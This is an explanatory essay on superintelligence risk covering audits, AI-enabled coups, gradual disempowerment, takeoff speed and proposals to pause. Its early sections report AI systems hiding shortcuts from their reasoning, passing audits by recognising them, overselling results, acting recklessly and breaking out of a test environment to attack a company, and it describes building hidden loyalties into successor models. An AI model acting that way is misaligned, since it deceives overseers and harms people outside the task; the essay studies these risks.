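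Both views predict the first three findings, so only the last two rows help much in choosing between them, and those two support opposite views. What the fourth finding shows also depends on whether strong models behave well because of their training or because they notice that someone is testing them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this in explaining why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

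How much evidence a passed audit provides depends on the system being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has bad aims, and that a system with good aims passes an audit 95% of the time. If a system with bad aims is bad at hiding them and passes only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of bad aims from 20% to under 3%. If it usually recognises audits and passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to 19%. Many current models may be like the first case. A superintelligence would be much more like the second, so a pass would be almost no evidence that its aims are good.

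Training can also make a fault harder to see without removing it. Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the first number would have thought the training had worked. The model needn't have planned this, since the penalty favoured reasoning that left the shortcut out.

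### Whether today's faults will grow

Whether a fault in a weak system grows depends on its cause, so not every fault should be treated as an early version of a disaster. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sums up the reasonable worry that such faults will grow.

Some faults come from misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, assuming this was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A more intelligent system should make fewer such mistakes.

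Other faults come from flawed training, which developers can correct. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. In that comparison, what the model had learned to do for rewards mattered more than how capable it was.

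Recklessness is more worrying, because understanding the situation better doesn't fix it. Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged that its actions might do real harm and carried on. If training keeps rewarding persistence on longer and harder tasks, this fault could well get worse, unless developers also reward stopping. A fault can also become more dangerous without becoming more common. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could find forms of cheating that are more harmful and harder to detect. AISI already treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds, because the AI that checks the transcripts may miss some cases.

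Developers are also likely to fix some faults much sooner than others. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models oversell their work, though its author acknowledges giving them unusually difficult tasks with results that are hard to check. In ordinary programming, failed tests soon expose exaggeration, and developers can train against it. A superintelligence would do much more work that people can't easily check, so its developers might keep rewarding exaggeration without knowing it.

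## How an obedient superintelligence could still do harm

Even if developers learn to build superintelligent systems that do exactly what the people in charge of them want, a lot will still depend on who those people are and what they ask for. Society could also gradually change in ways nobody wanted, even if every system did its job properly. Grey and Segerie call this a systemic risk, meaning one that doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly.

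### Ruling without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to put down revolts, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing all three jobs for one person. Even successful alignment techniques wouldn't remove the danger, because someone could use them to make AI loyal to themselves.

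A coup could start with an army replacing soldiers with robots to keep up with a rival. The developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, some of the robots might obey. A coup might not need many of them. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten carried out a coup in Ghana. Coups that small succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene.

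The head of an AI company could act more quietly. Once AI does the company's research, he or she could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, and no other human would need to know. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until systems that secretly served the company's head were running weapons and government offices.

A leader with sole use of the best AI might not even need robots in the army. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion human-level AI workers. They get this range by dividing the company's likely computing power by estimates of what a human brain uses, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Even a million expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers working around the clock for one person would be hard for anyone else to match.

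Competition is the most natural protection. If several companies have AI of similar quality, they can check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and governments can buy from more than one of them. A company that falls behind can also catch up, as Google DeepMind has done. But a small lead could become a huge one if AI research speeds itself up. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress within four months of AI fully automating AI research. A company four months ahead would then lead by as much as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a head of state who commands systems bought from all of them.

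Rules could help. Davidson and colleagues want governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and they want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need more access than companies usually give. In one experiment, teams that could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

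A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors still expect them to work fairly often, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. They also point out that nobody yet knows who will be able to try, so even powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%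 of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has pushed them to build schools and extend political rights.

AI could weaken this dependence through a series of individually sensible decisions. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gets ahead, so its rivals do the same. Wages may rise at first, while people do the tasks that AI can't, and then collapse as those tasks run out. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies, so it loses less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to oil-funded states, which need little tax from their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

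People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose their spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while the whole economy grows by 20% a year because AI-run businesses trade mostly with one another. After 20 years, people spend 1.8 times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 3%, and few businesses have much reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

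Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. This could protect incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Norway is a hopeful example among oil states because it stayed democratic as it grew rich. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI replaces most workers. Giving people shares in AI companies might protect them better than benefits would, although a government could seize the shares, as governments have seized property before.

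*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because if millions of people lost their jobs, they could vote or strike to stop the process while they still had some leverage. They would be less likely to succeed if their government feared falling behind a rival country, or if AI-run police could predict and break up protests. No economy has ever run without human labour, so nobody knows how strongly institutions would drift once they stopped needing it. Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift.

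### A century of progress in a decade

Both of these dangers would be harder to manage if everything happened quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that, once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together, the following decade would bring at least a century's worth of technological progress. They start from a standard economic formula:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

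The exponent of 0.75 accounts for the partial duplication of work among researchers working at the same time. Dividing by the level of technology accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in the formula keeps technology improving by a steady 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

A century of technological progress in a decade takes roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold to make technology improve ten times as fast, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers would use up the easier ideas ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620.

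AI could supply far more than that. In the cautious scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and AI doesn't set off runaway improvement in its own software. The research effort AI supplies still grows fivefold a year, because each year its software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running it doubles. Over ten years, that effort grows about ten-million-fold, which would bring more than 300 years of progress according to the formula.

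Research also needs laboratories, experiments and patients for drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which AI effort would reach if it grew just 2.5-fold a year. This allowance is the weakest part of their argument, because extra thinking may be a poor substitute for experiments, as it may be in AI research. They also tried a formula in which adding researchers helps much less, and conceded that their case then "no longer seems clear". They reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development lagged.

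Human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb on Japan three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

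### Weapons before defences

Rapid invention is dangerous when it produces a weapon before people have built a defence against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny drones. A drone the size of a large beetle takes up about 32 cubic centimetres, so one for every person on Earth would roughly fill a large aircraft hangar. Obedient AI would help build such weapons if the wrong person controlled it. Defensive inventions could also lead to war. A country with a missile defence good enough to remove the fear of retaliation might feel pressure to launch a nuclear attack before its rivals had the same protection.

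Defenders would have AI too, and could often get the best systems first. This works well for software, because AI can find a flaw and write a fix, which a company can send to millions of computers within days. Biological threats are harder to defend against. Some defences already exist, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, but people have to make and install them.

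Suppose AI designs a new pathogen and a good defence against it in the same week. If an attacker needs six months to produce the pathogen and the world needs three years to install the defence, people are exposed for two and a half years. Better AI would help less than having the defensive equipment in place beforehand. Drones pose a similar problem, since building a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting people against one.

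### Decisions that can't be undone

Bad governments usually end because the ruler dies, supporters change their minds or a rival country becomes stronger. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so that the regime's original values outlived its founders. AI could also watch everyone for signs of dissent. If the regime controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could overtake it.

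Space could make an early lead permanent. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could eventually dwarf all industry on Earth. The first country or company to build it might dominate the others without using force. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that other star systems may be easy to defend, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. This is the most speculative part of their argument, but it requires only that one country get far enough ahead.

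People may also have to decide how to treat AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. Companies have a reason to make AI companions act as if they have feelings, and a reason to train other systems to deny having any, so neither behaviour is much evidence of whether a system is conscious. Society could make a terrible mistake by creating huge numbers of beings that suffer and giving them no protection, or by giving every copy of an AI a vote and so handing political power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

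One answer is to make early decisions temporary. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement missions beyond the solar system until they had thought longer, with a superintelligence's help, about how to divide up the space there. But people who gain from a temporary arrangement usually want to keep it. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources it makes available to a 20% chance of getting them all. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

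### What can wait for a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is sensible to leave some of these problems until an aligned superintelligence can solve them, but not those that arise before then or that people can solve only before then.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | AI would soon overtake anything found by hand |
| Technology for reshaping people's values | Mostly | It would probably arrive late |
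| Settling other star systems | Partly | An early agreement could postpone it until better advice exists |
| New weapons | No | They could arrive before AI that can manage them |
| Seizures of power | No | Weaker AI might be enough, and the winner would control the superintelligence |
| Agreements between rivals to share power | No | Whoever wins loses the incentive to agree |

Good advice also has to reach people who will use it. In 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Elected officials serve for years, and treaties can take years to negotiate. A superintelligence might write an excellent treaty in a minute, but governments might still take three years to sign it.

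### Safeguards that work against each other

Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse, as when access to powerful AI is restricted. Suppose each person who can use a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of misusing it each year. With ten users, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1% a year, and with a thousand it is 63%. That is a good reason to restrict access to a system that can design pathogens. But if only one person can use the best AI, nobody else can stop that person from seizing power.

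Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different AI abilities. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons. AI that is good at hacking should go first to the people who protect important computer systems. AI that gives strategic advice should usually be widely available, so that no one group has much better advice than its opponents. These rules are sensible, but a very capable system would have all these abilities, so its developers would have to reliably block some requests and allow others.

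Merging the leading AI companies into one government project involves a similar trade-off. It could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money for safety and make the models harder to steal. But it would also leave no outside group with enough skill to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties, and make the army depend on a single supplier. Davidson and his co-authors would avoid merging the companies unless it proved necessary to reduce other risks.

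Surveillance that catches someone making a pathogen can also catch a dissident. Giving AI systems property or political rights might prevent great cruelty if they can suffer, but it could speed up people's loss of influence.

An AI that always follows orders will help with a coup if the person it answers to tells it to, so Davidson and colleagues want AI to refuse illegal orders. Someone then has to decide how it should behave in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law says. If it defers to the president, it may help end a democracy, but if it relies on its own reading of the law, people have given it a decision they may not be able to take back.

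## Whether an earlier arrival makes a bad outcome more likely

The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time people have to prepare for it, so an earlier arrival probably makes a bad outcome more likely. But the speed of takeoff seems to matter more than the date, and waiting also has drawbacks and dangers.

### Less time, closer rivals

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that developers need enough time at each stage of AI to make sure the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI could do most of the alignment research, but how much it achieved would still depend on how much time it had.

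Governments need time too. Suppose they need eight years to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, train inspectors and find out whether inspection works. If they started now, they would finish about six years early if superintelligence arrived in 2040, but would still be negotiating if it arrived in 2029.

A near date also increases the pressure from rivals, because a delay of even a few months could decide who gets superintelligence first. In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. To see what a country should do, suppose it values a future under its own leadership at 100, one under its rival's at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0, and that it would win any race it entered.

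| What the rival does | Average value of rushing | Average value of going slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 50 | 20 |
| Goes slowly | 50 | 67.5 |

On these numbers, the country should rush only if it expects its rival to. Neither country gains by rushing while the other goes slowly, so an agreement to go slowly could last if each trusted the other to keep it. But the leaders also have to believe in the danger. If they think rushing carries only a 5% risk of extinction and going slowly carries none, rushing is worth 95 to them and going slowly 75, so they will rush whatever the rival does.

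### The date and the speed of takeoff

Superintelligence can arrive early or late, whether the takeoff is slow or fast. These invented dates show what each combination would allow.

| Case | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | What people could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and slow | 2028 | 2036 | Begin poorly prepared, but study each new system and negotiate rules as evidence comes in |
| Early and fast | 2028 | 2029 | Use only the methods and rules that exist by about 2028 |
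| Late and slow | 2045 | 2053 | Prepare for two decades, then correct mistakes for eight years |
| Late and fast | 2045 | 2046 | Prepare for two decades, with little time to find out whether the preparations work |

In the early and slow case, superintelligence arrives ten years sooner than in the late and fast case. But people get eight years of experience with roughly human-level AI instead of one, and that may well be worth more than the extra time to prepare in the late case.

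*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to think an earlier arrival makes a bad outcome more likely. Safety researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. In one version of Bostrom's model, a finished system starts with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Research then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, which brings it down to about 10%. Research before the system exists cuts the risk by only 5% a year, so 16 months of that earlier research would bring it down to about 19%. The rates are guesses, but it is plausible that a year of safety research around the time the system is finished reduces the risk as much as several years of research now.

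A fast takeoff would use up that valuable time. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that better software has driven about half of recent AI progress and suggests that software might improve ten times as fast once AI can do all AI research. If the other half of progress kept its old pace, AI would improve 5.5 times as fast overall. Five years of ordinary progress would then take 11 months, possibly just as AI was acquiring extremely dangerous abilities.

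An early arrival also has an advantage, because training the most powerful AI currently takes enormous data centres that inspectors can find. The blogger Scott Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that chips and methods keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually need only the computers a university can afford. Governments would then find it almost impossible to check that nobody was building one. A late start could also make takeoff faster, since more computing power would be available.

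### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from conditions that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building one to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years on average.

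People could also wait for superintelligence to become safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by just under 2 percentage points, raising the 81% chance of success by about one part in 40. But one person in 40 would die during that year, so waiting any longer gains nothing.

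That death rate is too high for the next few years. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be 200 million deaths annually, but the real number is about 60 million. Carlsmith uses the real rate, about 0.75% a year. With that rate in Bostrom's model, the best wait is about 20 years and the risk falls to 6%. The right answer is probably in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

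The model also counts only people who are already alive. A 19% chance of extinction can be acceptable in it because all of those people would otherwise die within a century or so, even though humanity would not die out. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says other factors matter in deciding which date would be best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

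Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for humanity as a whole. He supposes that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, which he thinks researchers could easily manage for at least a few years. Once research cuts the risk by less than that each year, further delay adds to the total danger, so the comparison also counts against waiting until superintelligence is almost certain to be safe.

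### How a pause could backfire

These calculations assume that the pause works. If only careful developers stop, less careful ones take the lead. Carlsmith worries about democracies losing their lead to authoritarian governments, which might use AI to dominate permanently. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI development into military projects, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent alignment work.

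A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose companies stopped training more capable models for five years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year. When they resumed, they would have 32 times as many chips and could make years of progress in one jump. People would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well, and chipmakers would probably build less anyway if their customers weren't allowed to use the chips for larger training runs. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing progress instead of halting it.

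Better methods are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match the leader, if the leader made no further progress. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because there would be fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could hold for a few years, perhaps much longer, but doubts they could last for decades.

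He worries most that an international body strong enough to enforce a pause might concentrate power dangerously. That is a reason to prefer national rules where they are enough, since a regulator doesn't need to control any AI to forbid a company from training a model.

### What people are asking for

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then jointly raise a limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.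 Most of the delay would therefore come at the stage where it is most valuable in Bostrom's model.

This would be a slowdown only by comparison. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The planners don't want a much longer delay because they expect the deal to fall apart eventually, as arms control agreements have. They also expect each country to hide some chips. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. By the eight-month estimate, a project with 1.5% of a leader's computing power could take about four years to match a leader that stood still. Matching that leader is much easier than setting off an intelligence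 explosion, but there is still less room for error than the estimate of more than a decade implies.

Reaching an agreement looks harder than inspecting for compliance. The planners find China's agreement plausible partly because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but this also gives the United States a reason to refuse. Carlsmith also points out that inspectors can't judge whether a new system is safe without learning a lot about how it works, and that each country would expect what they learned to reach the other.

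Other proposals would stop the most dangerous work instead of pacing it. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, but leave today's safe uses of AI alone. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and strong public support for it. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint set the standard for resuming so high that a pause could continue after it had stopped reducing the total danger.

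Paul Christiano had long expected takeoff to be fairly gradual. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately.

Some company leaders also want to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly, in an essay that said "progress will still seem fast" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. In July, Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a more cautious statement. They asked the American government to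 help build the tools that would make pacing possible, but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). None of these statements obliges a company to slow down, and each company still has a reason to wait for the others.

Opponents of a slowdown doubt the danger, the motives of people who warn about it, or both. According to Semafor, supporters of faster development dismissed the AI Futures Project's plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The plan doesn't depend on that idea, since even a 10% chance of destruction could justify a delay. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using safety rules to crush competitors, especially those that release their models openly. That suspicion is reasonable for testing rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but less convincing for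 a limit on the most capable models, which would restrict Anthropic before almost anyone else.

### How action would change the dates

Some forecasts estimate how soon superintelligence would be technically possible if nobody held development back, rather than when it will arrive. If any of these proposals succeeded, superintelligence would arrive later than those forecasts suggest.

The difference could be large, because governments are most likely to act if superintelligence looks close. Suppose that without a slowdown it is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2045. If it is on course for 2029, the warning signs are obvious, and there is a 40% chance that governments impose a ten-year delay. If it is on course for 2045, nobody acts before 2030. The chance of arrival by 2030 is then 50% if we ignore what governments might do, and 30% if we include it.

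If governments imposed the delay and superintelligence arrived in 2039, the forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 wouldn't necessarily have been wrong, and nobody could check what would have happened without the delay. Attempts to slow AI could also bring the date forward. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause might alert governments to the technology's value and intensify the race, and a company that expected a freeze might hurry to finish its next model before the freeze began.

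The AI Futures Project can forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and recommend that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 without contradicting itself, because the forecast applies only if development continues unchecked.
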